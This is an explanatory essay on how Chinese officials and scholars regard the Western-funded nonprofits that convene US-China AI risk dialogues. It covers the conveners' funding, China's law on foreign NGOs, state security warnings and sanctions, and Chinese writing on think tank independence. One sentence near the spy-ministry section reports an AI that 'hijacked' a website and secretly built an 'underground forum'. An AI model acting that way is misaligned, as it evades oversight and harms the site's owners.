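# How Chinese officials and scholars see the Western-funded nonprofits that convene AI risk talks

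## Which organisations convene AI risk talks with Chinese experts, and who funds them?

Since about 2019, Chinese and Western experts have been meeting in private to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence, including autonomous weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the possible loss of human control over very capable systems. Governments organise few of these meetings. Nonprofits, known in the field as conveners, do much of the organising. They choose whom to invite, set the agenda and run the sessions. Two of the most prominent, the Safe AI Forum and the Brookings Institution, are American charities, and philanthropists in the United States and Australia have paid for their dialogues.

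It is hard to tell how Beijing sees these conveners, because Chinese sources seldom discuss any of them by name. Outsiders therefore infer much of what they believe from Chinese law, general Chinese attitudes to American institutions, or the fact that Chinese experts attend. These inferences can be reasonable, but they are not direct evidence of what Chinese officials and scholars think. Many of the Chinese guests work at state universities and government think tanks, and Chinese officials have long accused Washington of trying to hold back their country's development, a charge usually known as containment. They could see a foreign charity that invites Chinese scientists to an English country house to discuss limits on AI as a disinterested host, an arm of American policy, or something in between whose meetings are still worth attending.

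### Official talks and unofficial ones

Diplomats classify these talks by the participants' official status. Track I talks are official talks between governments. Track II talks are unofficial and bring together experts and former officials, who speak only for themselves. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials attend in a personal capacity.

Participants in Track II meetings speak in a personal capacity, though this can be a formality. When Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, attends one, the other participants are unlikely to forget her old job. Speaking personally still lets a participant try out an idea that her government has not approved. If the idea is badly received, the government can say it never proposed it. However, nobody at the meeting can make commitments on anyone else's behalf.

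Official talks on AI risk have been rare. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the idea in November 2023, and their delegations met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits that meeting with an agreement later that year on human control over nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks for most of the next two years.

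The freeze formally ended in May 2026. After Donald Trump's visit to China of 13–15 May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, thought talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, confirmed that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade consultations, in the United States. It was the first under the trade mechanism, but the two sides had held earlier AI talks in Geneva. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as candid and constructive, the usual wording in such reports. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting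 with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) quoted Bessent's verdict in its headline.

A few days later Xi paid a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had settled on the term "super intelligence" for the subject. Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence".

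No published report confirms that the November round took place, although preparations were under way. Bessent spoke about the plans on 10 November, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised them as an exchange of testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, dated the round 27 November and named Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as the chairs of the September meeting. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the round as planned for that month.

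Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent went further, describing an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two governments have held two confirmed rounds of official AI talks in two and a half years, not counting this conversation between the presidents.

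Unofficial talks have been much more frequent. Brookings and its Chinese partner, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (CISS), had met nine times by February 2024, before the two governments had met on AI at all. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a Brookings commentary from that spring, says both teams worked discreetly, partly to give the governments the confidence to deal with each other directly. By then the teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use a nuclear weapon. Some months later the governments agreed on much the same thing. The experts may deserve some credit, but the order of events doesn't establish that they influenced the governments, because the United States, Britain and France had already publicly committed themselves to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022.

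Regular official talks would probably not make the unofficial ones redundant, because He Lifeng and Bessent, who run the official talks, are responsible for trade and finance and also have to negotiate over tariffs. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, called a sweeping framework for US-China cooperation unrealistic and asked for narrower work: technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, exercises on shared scenarios, common terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents. Experts can do much of this without a minister present. According to aisafetychina, views like Xiao's are not government policy, but they help shape the Chinese debate. None of the Chinese experts in the newsletter's round-up comments on the nonprofits that might host such work.

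One American argument for talking to China may hurt the conveners. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were defending official talks, but a wary Chinese security official could easily apply the same reasoning to a meeting of scientists. That is a guess, and no Chinese source cited here makes the argument.

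### The Safe AI Forum

The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together. The Forum began inside FAR.AI, a Californian nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety. FAR.AI developed the first IDAIS meeting, held in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk. Heide and McGurk later co-founded the Forum, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. IDAIS met again in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice that September.

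At first the Forum was a fiscally sponsored project. Under this American arrangement, an established charity accepts donations for a new venture, holds its money and extends its own tax-exempt status to it. The venture usually has no separate legal existence. FAR.AI, a research laboratory in California, lists the first three IDAIS meetings among the events of this period, so it was most likely legally responsible for the Forum's money when Chinese scientists met with the Forum in Beijing. This matters when judging whether the Forum was independent at the time.

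FAR.AI dates the Safe AI Forum's separation to the second half of 2024 and announced its completion on 1 May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The Forum is now a charity in its own right under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, so it pays no federal income tax on donations, its American donors can deduct their gifts, and it may not take part in election campaigns.

The Forum still has ties to FAR.AI, its former parent, as is ordinary for a spin-out. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, sits on the Forum's board in a personal capacity to provide continuity and strategic guidance, and the two teams stay in close contact because their missions overlap. The Forum is independent in the sense that it is legally separate from FAR.AI and belongs to no government, but Gleave helps oversee it.

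The founders came to the Forum through FAR.AI, and Gleave took his doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, one of the Western scientists behind IDAIS. These people come from the AI safety research community, which overlaps a good deal with effective altruism, the movement behind some of the Forum's money. That overlap is weak evidence of any one person's beliefs. The Forum's purpose is better documented. It exists to advance global action against extreme AI risk, and besides holding the dialogues it conducts research and advises other organisations on international cooperation.

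### Brookings and the three Carnegies

The Brookings Institution, founded in 1916, is one of the best-known think tanks in Washington, and AI is only a small part of its work. Its dialogue with CISS covers AI in national security. The two teams kept meeting through two American presidencies and the pandemic.

The Safe AI Forum invites scientists from several countries to a meeting that it runs. Brookings and CISS instead convene their dialogue jointly, with Brookings bringing an American team and CISS a Chinese one. Brookings is therefore closer to the leader of the American side than to a host, so it is slightly inaccurate to ask whether Chinese participants regard it as a neutral host.

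Brookings has also remained a place to discuss the subject in public. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, covered a Brookings discussion in October 2026. The headline is friendly to dialogue and does not address Brookings' independence.

Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, gave his name to many institutions, and they are often confused. Three of them are separate organisations with different roles. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, founded in 1910, is a think tank in Washington with centres abroad. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, founded in 1911, is a foundation that makes grants. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, founded in 1914, is a smaller body in New York that works on ethics.

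Only the Endowment can seriously be counted among the conveners here, and on AI the case is limited. Its best-known AI work is research by Matt Sheehan, a fellow there, on how Chinese officials and scholars write the country's AI regulations. The Endowment has experience running unofficial talks with Chinese institutes, and in 2021 it published the results of one such exchange, with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, on cyber threats to nuclear command systems. But it does not appear to run a standing AI dialogue with Chinese experts like those of Brookings or IDAIS. It may well hold private meetings, as Brookings did for years without much publicity. On the public evidence it belongs with the institutions that study Chinese AI policy, and what Chinese writers say about its research is weak evidence of how they see conveners.

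### Who pays

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in the United States, and much of its early focus was on low-cost health measures such as mosquito nets. Some adherents then concluded that preventing a catastrophe for all of humanity would do even more good, and they were worrying about advanced AI years before most governments considered it. The movement has no membership roll, so "an EA organisation" is a loose description. Its largest source of funds has been the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX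 collapsed in 2022 and who later went to prison for fraud.

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the Safe AI Forum, totalling $1,167,513, to support its work on AI policy. By comparison, it recommended $2.5 million in a single grant to GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. The Forum's other known backer is the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which grew out of the Hewlett-Packard fortune. Packard gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each time for twelve months. Its grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists the Forum under a longer name than the one it uses in public, which is useful for finding the charity's tax returns. Brookings named the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles and the Minderoo Foundation in Australia as the funders of its dialogue but gave no amounts.

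| Funder | Donor's country | Recipient | Amount | Date | Historically close to EA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | United States | Safe AI Forum, for AI policy work | $1,167,513 in two grants | Between 2023 and late 2025, to judge by the names of the two bodies | Yes |
| Packard Foundation | United States | Safe AI Forum, for IDAIS | $300,000 | 2025 | No |
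| Packard Foundation | United States | Safe AI Forum, core support for IDAIS | $150,000 | 2026 | No |
| Berggruen Institute | United States | Brookings–CISS dialogue | Not stated | Some time in 2019–2024 | No |
| Minderoo Foundation | Australia | Brookings–CISS dialogue | Not stated | Some time in 2019–2024 | No |

The known grants to the Forum come to about $1.62 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave 72% and Packard 28%. The true shares could be quite different, because outsiders can count only the grants that the funders or the Forum choose to disclose. An American charity must let the public inspect its annual tax return, Form 990, but it may withhold its donors' names from the public copy.

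"American money" is accurate for every known grant to the Safe AI Forum, but not for the Brookings dialogue, which is funded by Minderoo, the foundation of Andrew and Nicola Forrest. Their wealth comes from the Australian mining company Fortescue, which sells most of its iron ore to China, so some of the dialogue's funding may well have come originally from Chinese steelmakers. Because Australia is an American ally, a critic in Beijing could still accurately call it "Western money".

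"EA money" is a fair, if crude, description of Open Philanthropy's grants, which make up most of the Forum's known funding. It is wrong for Packard, an old family foundation that gives mainly to conservation, science and reproductive health. Packard named IDAIS as the purpose of its grants, whereas Open Philanthropy described its own as support for AI policy work. Open Philanthropy's grants may still have helped IDAIS indirectly, since in a small organisation a grant for policy work can free other funds for a dialogue. The label is also wrong for the Brookings dialogue, as neither named funder comes out of the effective altruism movement.

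Packard filed its 2026 grant under the heading "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". The heading is Packard's own classification and has no bearing on what scientists discuss at IDAIS, but a convener might prefer not to show it to a Chinese ministry.

### Independent, impartial, neutral, acceptable

Independence, impartiality, neutrality and acceptability are different things, though people who argue about conveners often treat them as the same. A convener is independent if no government or funder directs it, and impartial if it treats the sides in a dialogue evenly. Neutrality is more demanding, because it requires having no stake in the outcome and no allegiance to either side. Acceptability requires only that both sides be willing to attend, whether or not they think the convener is neutral.

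Brookings is a private institution with many funders, and it describes itself as independent. Its AI dialogue with Chinese experts took an impartial approach to defining terms. When the two teams began a glossary, they directly compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published and did not try to force both sides into one definition.

But Brookings is plainly not neutral. In the same commentary that describes the glossary, it advised the American government to work with allies and partners "to broaden support for its vision". That is normal for a Washington think tank, but it is advice to one side on how to win over everybody else. Brookings also uses the word "neutral" loosely. It wrote that the teams had met in neutral countries, but the ninth meeting was in Munich, and Germany is a NATO ally of the United States.

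The Tsinghua team kept attending the talks anyway. They found Brookings acceptable, and could have done so while knowing exactly which side it was on.

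## How does the Chinese state treat foreign foundations and nonprofits?

The Tsinghua scholars who kept meeting Brookings work at a state university, so their dealings with a foreign nonprofit also involve the state. Chinese police have supervised foreign nonprofits since 1 January 2017 under the Law on the Administration of Activities of Overseas Nongovernmental Organizations in the Mainland of China. A foundation, think tank or charity from outside the mainland that wants to operate there, even for two days, has to deal with the Ministry of Public Security or one of its provincial bureaus. The law was written for foreign nonprofits in general, so it is only indirect evidence of what officials think of those that convene AI talks.

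### A law that the police drafted

The Ministry of Public Security drafted China's law on managing the activities of foreign nonprofits, and the standing committee of the national legislature passed it in April 2016 by 147 votes to 1, with one abstention, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities*. Yang Huanning, then a vice-minister of public security, had presented an early version in December 2014. He told the legislators that foreign nonprofits had been good for public welfare in China, and that the state should now guide them, supervise them and bring everything they did under legal management.

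China's 2016 law on foreign nonprofits both encourages and restricts them. In the official English text, which the Beijing police publish, Article 8 promises rewards to foreign nonprofits that make outstanding contributions to public welfare. Article 5 forbids them to threaten national security or ethnic unity, harm China's "national and social interests", or engage in or finance political activities. JETRO, the Japanese trade-promotion agency, lists the law among China's main national security legislation.

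According to ChinaFile, an online magazine of the Asia Society in New York, a foreign nonprofit can work legally on the mainland either by opening a representative office or by filing a temporary activity.

To open an office in China, a foreign nonprofit must have existed and been active abroad for more than two years. It must also find a Chinese supervisory body, which the law calls an "organization in charge of operations", from a list that the authorities publish. Once that body consents, the nonprofit has 30 days to apply to the police, with evidence of where its money comes from, and the police have 60 days to decide. Once registered, the office submits a plan of activities every year and an audited report on the year before. The supervisory body vouches for the office, but under Article 40 it also helps the police investigate the office.

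A young charity may not qualify. If the police count the two years from the Safe AI Forum's recent separation from FAR.AI, the Forum would not meet the requirement until late 2026 or 2027.

Many foreign nonprofits accepted these terms. Beijing Normal University's philanthropy institute counted 99 registered offices and 76 filed temporary activities in the law's first five months.

### What a two-day AI workshop in Shanghai would take

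An American AI safety charity with no office in China needs a Chinese partner before it can hold a workshop in Shanghai. Under Article 16, the partner must be a state organ, a people's organisation (an official mass body such as the trade union federation), a public institution such as a state university, or a social organisation. Companies do not qualify, so a Chinese AI developer could presumably send speakers but could not be the partner.

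| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before filing | Charity and partner | Sign a written agreement. The partner also obtains whatever approvals state rules require of it |
| 5 May | Partner | File with the Shanghai police: proof that the charity legally exists, the agreement, the workshop's name, purpose, place and dates, its costs and sources of funds, the partner's bank details and its approvals |
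| Before any spending in China | Charity | Send the money to the partner's bank account, where the partner earmarks it and accounts for it separately |
| 20–21 May | Charity | Run the workshop under the name on the filing, without recruiting members or asking for donations |
| 20 June | Charity and partner | Report to the police in writing on what they did and how they spent the money |

The partner does most of the paperwork, filling in forms on a Ministry of Public Security website and then booking an appointment at a police service hall, according to an official manual that ChinaFile reproduces. Foreign guests are also subject to the law on entry and exit, which the Shanghai Public Security Bureau lists next to the nonprofit law on its page for overseas organisations.

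The partner files documents for the record and does not need a police permit, but this gives it less freedom than it might seem to. It cannot file without its own approvals, and the police can order it to stop the workshop if they believe the event breaches Article 5.

The rule on funding matters most for conveners because the partner must show where the money comes from. This gives Chinese officials a better source on a convener's funding than its website, and the police may well learn who pays for a workshop even if the charity has never published its donors' names. It is unclear from the text whether the partner need only name the charity or whether the police can also ask who gave the charity its money.

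If a charity skipped the filing, the police could ban the event, confiscate money and, in serious cases, detain those directly responsible for up to ten days. They could punish a Chinese partner in the same way if it knowingly helped, and the charity could not work on the mainland again for five years. Political activity, illegally obtaining state secrets and spreading harmful information carry up to fifteen days' detention, even where nobody has committed a crime. The Ministry of Public Security can also put the charity on an "unwelcome list" for these acts, which permanently ends its work on the mainland. Foreigners risk deportation. The professor who signed the agreement is more exposed than a foreign organiser, who can choose never to return to China, because the professor lives there.

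The law does not define political activity. A session on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities is probably safe. A session that drafts joint advice to governments, as IDAIS meetings do, is harder to classify, and the police would have to decide. They seem to have allowed such sessions, since IDAIS met in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025.

Those two meetings need not have followed the procedure in the table. Under Article 53 of the nonprofit law, foreign schools, academic organisations and institutes of natural science or engineering follow other state rules when they cooperate with Chinese counterparts. Oxford could probably hold a workshop with Tsinghua under those rules. Brookings probably could not, because Article 2 expressly includes think tanks among the organisations the law covers. The Safe AI Forum could argue that either set of rules applies to it.

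A convener can also avoid the procedure by meeting outside mainland China, since the law covers only activities on the mainland. Three of the five IDAIS meetings took place in Europe. Chinese guests still need permission to travel to such meetings, under separate rules.

### The spy ministry's warnings

Under Article 43, national security departments share responsibility for supervising foreign nonprofits. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, also uses the social media platform WeChat to warn the public about foreign spies, and some of its posts mention nonprofits.

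In May 2024 China's Ministry of State Security accused foreign NGOs and foundations of stealing geographical, meteorological and biological data from Chinese nature reserves, according to Dang in *China's spy ministry raises alert over foreign NGO theft of 'environmental data'*. In one case, the ministry said, a foreign professor had collected data on a wetland and a forest under cover of academic cooperation. In the other, a foreign university had worked with the scientific staff of a reserve in the south-west, with support from a foreign nonprofit. The ministry named none of them.

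On 11 May 2025, the state security ministry published an espionage case involving an academic with ties to an overseas nonprofit. Global Times' *State security authorities disclose espionage case involving Chinese scholar providing sensitive data* (2025) describes how Li, a young university scholar, met a foreigner, "K", through an exchange programme. K belonged to the nonprofit and had good connections at international journals. Li offered data in return for help with publishing. K asked for a Chinese company's data and kept asking after Li explained that it was classified, so Li arranged an internship at the company for his student, who was to collect it. State security officers intervened before any data left the country. The case has nothing to do with AI, but a suspicious official could imagine prestigious foreigners at an AI dialogue seeking a company's secrets from an ambitious Chinese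 researcher in much the same way.

That September the ministry said operatives had entered remote parts of the south-west disguised as mountaineers and charity workers. They offered medical aid to win villagers' trust, then recruited guides to help them investigate local politics and resources, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security discloses espionage case involving overseas individuals* (2025). The ministry attributed the operation to a "foreign organization".

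When the ministry warns about academic contact, it usually blames foreign spy agencies. Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies conduct intelligence collection under guise of surveys* (2025) covered a ministry post of 20 March 2025 that described surveys, academic exchanges and hobby groups as cover for gathering meteorological, seismic and marine data. On 27 August 2025 the ministry described the case of a researcher called Zhang, who was touring a foreign university when a spy offered him paid consulting. Zhang sold the spy classified data and was arrested. According to Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026), the ministry warned on 7 June 2026 that foreign agencies were paying people for "research assignments" at military and technology exhibitions. The ministry did not accuse a nonprofit in any of these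 posts, as reported, but a Chinese scholar who read them would have good reason to be careful about an invitation from abroad.

The ministry's handful of posts about nonprofits is poor evidence of a campaign against nonprofits in particular, because the ministry warns the public about many other threats. Purbrick (2025), in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington that includes the Zhang case, counted 269 posts by the ministry in 2025. Some warned about smart televisions and card games with suspect maps. Purbrick thinks the ministry wants to teach people about security and also to make them hostile to the West, especially the United States.

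The ministry's 2026 warnings about AI concern other threats. Global Times' *Foreign spy agencies target China's core sectors, rare earths and AI* summarises a 17 May notice in which the ministry listed AI, rare earths and semiconductors among the industries from which foreign spy agencies were trying to steal technology. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* sets out the six risks that the minister, Chen Yixin, described in an article on AI published on 13 September: political subversion, cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopoly over the technology, strain on social governance and a transformation of warfare. Under monopoly, Chen complained of countries that use entity lists and technology controls in the name of national security, applying the containment charge to AI. HK01's summary does not mention foundations or nonprofits.

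The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security* pointed out that Chen did not mention existential risk or slowing AI down. Existential risk is the danger that brings IDAIS scientists together. The threats Chen named were "hostile forces" and foreign intelligence agencies, and he singled out two American models for their hacking abilities.

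Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thought the article drew a red line for the official AI talks that Beijing and Washington were preparing. He told the New York Times that Beijing approached such talks as an adversary, according to Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*. Gao may well be right about the ministry, but Xi agreed to an official dialogue on AI risks less than two weeks after the article came out, so Chen, its author, either did not want to stop the talks or could not. Chen also repeated Xi's line that AI development must take account of the well-being of all humanity, according to Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). Four days after the article, 中新网's *AI"劫持"网站并偷建"地下论坛" 国安部披露细节* (2026) carried details from the ministry about AI that had "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground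 forum", which is closer to what the conveners worry about.

### When American money becomes an accusation

Chinese officials and state media use funding to discredit American nonprofits. Their favourite example is the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a private body in Washington that Congress created in the 1980s to support democratic groups abroad. In 2026, People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, published *NED report reveals US funding for ideological influence campaigns abroad*. The article begins by noting that Congress provides almost all of the endowment's money. It then reports that the endowment had over 1,900 projects in 2025, with more than $13 million for work on China, about a quarter of its spending in Asia. It concludes that the endowment is the "white-gloved hand" of American foreign policy. The Chinese foreign ministry made much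 the same case in its own reports in 2022 and 2024.

The premise about money is true, but it doesn't prove the rest of the argument, because an organization can accept public money without following government orders. The argument also depends on Congress providing the money, and Congress is not among the known funders of the Safe AI Forum or the Brookings dialogue. Applying it to Packard or Open Philanthropy would require showing that a private American fortune serves the American government.

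Some Chinese texts skip that step. A security notice on the website of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes a foreign nonprofit that hired a consultancy in Shenzhen to look for forced labour in supply chains linked to Xinjiang. The notice accuses such nonprofits of eagerly serving a Western plan to use Xinjiang to contain China. The accusation rests on what the nonprofit was looking for and who would benefit. A critic could bring the same charge against a privately funded nonprofit that convenes AI risk talks if its proposals seemed likely to slow China down.

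Sanctions show whom Beijing punishes, so they are a better guide than its rhetoric. In December 2019 the foreign ministry announced sanctions over the Hong Kong protests on the NED and four other American organisations, including Human Rights Watch, which refuses government money. In April 2023 the ministry sanctioned the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank with mainly private donors, which had given Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, an award and a platform to speak in New York. The ministry severely restricted cooperation between the institute and Chinese universities and other institutions.

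Two months after the Hudson sanctions, Xi received Bill Gates in Beijing and called him an old friend. The Gates Foundation, which is also American and far richer than Hudson, works mainly on health and poverty and has an office in Beijing.

Government funding cannot explain which organisations Beijing punishes and which it receives, since it has punished Human Rights Watch, which takes none. The subject of the work explains more, because health is safer than human rights, but it doesn't explain everything. The spy ministry's complaint of May 2024 was about data from nature reserves, and Brookings also publishes on Taiwan but has not been punished as Hudson was. Conduct fits the cases best. Beijing punished organisations that it believed had helped protesters in Hong Kong or honoured Taiwan's president, and funding mostly served to make the accusation more damaging. This interpretation rests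 on a few prominent cases, and Beijing has never published criteria.

If this reading is right, American philanthropic funding alone does not disqualify an AI convener. The convener would be in more danger if it took a position on Taiwan, for example, or campaigned for export controls on chips. Chen's article also makes clear that AI is a much more sensitive subject than malaria, and a convener whose guests discuss the inner workings of Chinese models is in a situation close to the Li case.

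### What officials have said about the conveners themselves

The Safe AI Forum, Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment are not among the targets in the published accounts of these warnings and sanctions. Chinese ministries publish much more than this, so an official comment on one of the three organizations may exist elsewhere.

Chinese universities do name the foreign conveners on their websites. A May 2026 news item from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院), *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, named the Safe AI Forum and an Oxford institute as joint hosts of that April's IDAIS meeting in London. It described the dialogues as a gathering of leading scientists and reported their warning that groups with limited technical skill might acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. A March 2026 CISS report likewise mentioned AI dialogues in Munich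 that February with Brookings and, separately, with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation body. Neither text is a government statement, and neither comments on the conveners' funding or independence.

The spy ministry rarely names the foreign nonprofits it accuses. It left out the names in May 2024, and in May 2025 it identified the foreigner only by a single letter and left his organisation anonymous. The ministry could therefore be deeply suspicious of the Safe AI Forum without ever naming it, so its silence is not evidence of approval.

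The foreign ministry has to name the organisations it sanctions, so not being named there is stronger evidence than silence elsewhere. Tsinghua held an AI dialogue with Brookings in February 2026 and then advertised it, which it could hardly have done if Brookings were under the restrictions that apply to Hudson. This is good evidence that Beijing tolerates Brookings, but it doesn't show that any official considers Brookings neutral or has even thought about who funds its AI dialogue.

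## What do Chinese scholars say about the independence of American think tanks?

Chinese scholars have been writing about American think tanks since at least the mid-1990s, often using Brookings as an example. Most of them wanted to know how China could build good think tanks of its own, especially after Xi Jinping began promoting the idea in 2013, so they judge the American ones mainly as sources of policy advice. Almost all of this work is about think tanks in general. One study covers technology as part of a wider topic, but none of the works discussed here addresses whether an American institution can fairly host talks on AI.

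In *Look Out for America's "Independent" Think Tanks*, a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Huanqiu, Ding (2013) complained that many scholars in China believed American think tanks were independent. Ding cited an admiring description of Brookings as an example. Ding had worked at a think tank for years and thought the American ones were too complex to generalise about.

### Many donors and a market for ideas

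In the mid-1990s Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who later became one of China's best-known scholars of AI governance, wrote *美国的思想库及对中国的借鉴*, an article on American think tanks and their lessons for China. He called the think tanks "relatively independent", with a lot of freedom to choose their subjects, methods and recommendations. He argued that competition kept them honest. Most of the thousand or more American think tanks had to raise their own money through donations, research contracts and book sales, and even Brookings, with its large endowment, had to raise part of its budget. They also published nearly everything, so rivals could attack weak arguments. When the think tank Resources for the Future proposed letting power stations trade pollution allowances, environmentalists fought the idea and researchers kept revising it before the George H. W. Bush administration adopted it.

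Xue wanted a similar market in China. He pointed out that in a recent dispute over the privileges of the special economic zones, Shenzhen's side could publish in mainland newspapers, while its critics had to publish in Hong Kong and Singapore.

Zi Zhongyun, a historian of the United States, made a related argument about the donors. In a lecture at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published as *Why Do Rich Americans Feel So Strongly About Charities?* (2010), she described tens of thousands of private American foundations as independent of the government, which gives them tax relief and supervises them by law. She was explaining philanthropy in general, not the funding of any dialogue with China.

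The most striking support for this view came from Li Yang, a vice-president of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He spoke in April 2015 at a forum on think tanks, the *中美智库高层论坛*, held by the Brookings-Tsinghua Center, which Brookings then ran with Tsinghua University. Li said that donors gave Brookings unrestricted money and that Brookings did not have to speak for them in return. His own academy received 1.8 billion yuan a year from the state. "We take the money," he said, so "we cannot not speak for the government". Li had reason to be polite about Brookings at its own event, but he did not have to be so frank about his own employer.

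Donors can influence a think tank without telling it what to write, because its managers know which projects will attract the next grant. Martin Indyk, then Brookings' executive vice-president, conceded at the same forum that companies ask what a gift will do for them. He recommended putting a "firewall" between donors and scholars and having many donors, since an institution with only one could get into trouble. His colleague Cheng Li, a Chinese-born American scholar who ran Brookings' China centre, said it had refused a drug company that wanted research on public health.

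Outsiders often have to take such assurances on trust. *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a study by the American Quincy Institute, scored the fifty leading think tanks in the United States on five yes-or-no questions about their funding and found only nine fully transparent. Indyk's point about relying on one donor is also more awkward for the Safe AI Forum than for Brookings, because Open Philanthropy accounts for a large share of the Forum's known funding. No Chinese scholar cited here has applied his point to the Forum.

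### The revolving door

Chinese scholars who doubt the independence of American think tanks point mainly to staff moving in and out of government, and less to funding. A new American president has about 4,000 posts to fill, and many of the candidates come from think tanks. When the other party wins, many of these people return to a think tank until their party is back in power. Chinese writers call this the revolving door (旋转门), and Wang Lili of Renmin University wrote a book about it with that title.

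Indyk, for example, advised Bill Clinton's presidential campaign, served in his government, moved to Brookings, left to work on the Israeli-Palestinian peace talks for John Kerry, and then returned to Brookings. He told his Chinese audience that moving between such jobs was an effective way for experts to turn ideas into policy. Xue also saw this movement as a strength, because it kept researchers in touch with universities and government.

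Ke Yinbin, secretary-general of the Charhar Institute, a private Chinese think tank, drew a different conclusion from the same facts. He told the 2015 forum that Brookings was "the least independent" if judged by the movement of its staff.

Zhou Wenxing and Cheng Kunpeng, then doctoral students in Shanghai, linked think tanks more directly to American strategy in *美国智库参与外交决策过程的路径与影响* (2018), a study of the think tanks' role in foreign policy. They interviewed China specialists at Brookings, Harvard and other institutions but did not say how many. They concluded that think tanks helped the United States rise and now help maintain its hegemony.

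Zhou and Cheng offered two cases. In one, the conservative Heritage Foundation pushed for a harder line on North Korea, and George W. Bush adopted one. They explained this by claiming that his main senior officials all came from Heritage, but Dick Cheney, Colin Powell, Donald Rumsfeld and Condoleezza Rice did not. Their other case is better. In late 2006 a bipartisan group set up by Congress recommended reducing American combat forces in Iraq. Three weeks later Frederick Kagan of the American Enterprise Institute and a retired general argued in the Washington Post for sending more troops. Kagan published a full plan in early January, and Bush announced a troop increase that month.

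But the Iraq case shows a think tank influencing a government, which isn't evidence that the government directed the think tank. The revolving door does show that many of these experts have worked for the American government and hope to do so again, which is a good reason not to call them neutral.

The revolving door also doesn't produce a single policy on China. Zhou and Cheng recount that in 2015 Robert Blackwill and Ashley Tellis urged Washington to balance against China and keep it out of Asian trade arrangements. Jeffrey Bader of Brookings responded with a paper in which he asked whether Americans were looking for enemies. Blackwill and Bader had both worked in the White House. A Chinese critic could fairly reply that the two were only arguing about how best to serve American interests. Zhou and Cheng found that no single think tank had dominated China policy for long.

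### It depends on the think tank

American think tanks vary widely, which supports the more careful position that independence differs from one institution to another. Zhou and Cheng sorted them into four types. Foundations, companies and individuals pay for "public education" institutes such as Brookings. Government departments pay for contract researchers such as the RAND Corporation and often influence what they study. Advocacy groups such as Heritage promote a political position, and former presidents found institutions such as the Carter Center to carry on their work. Zhou and Cheng added that most real think tanks are mixtures of these types.

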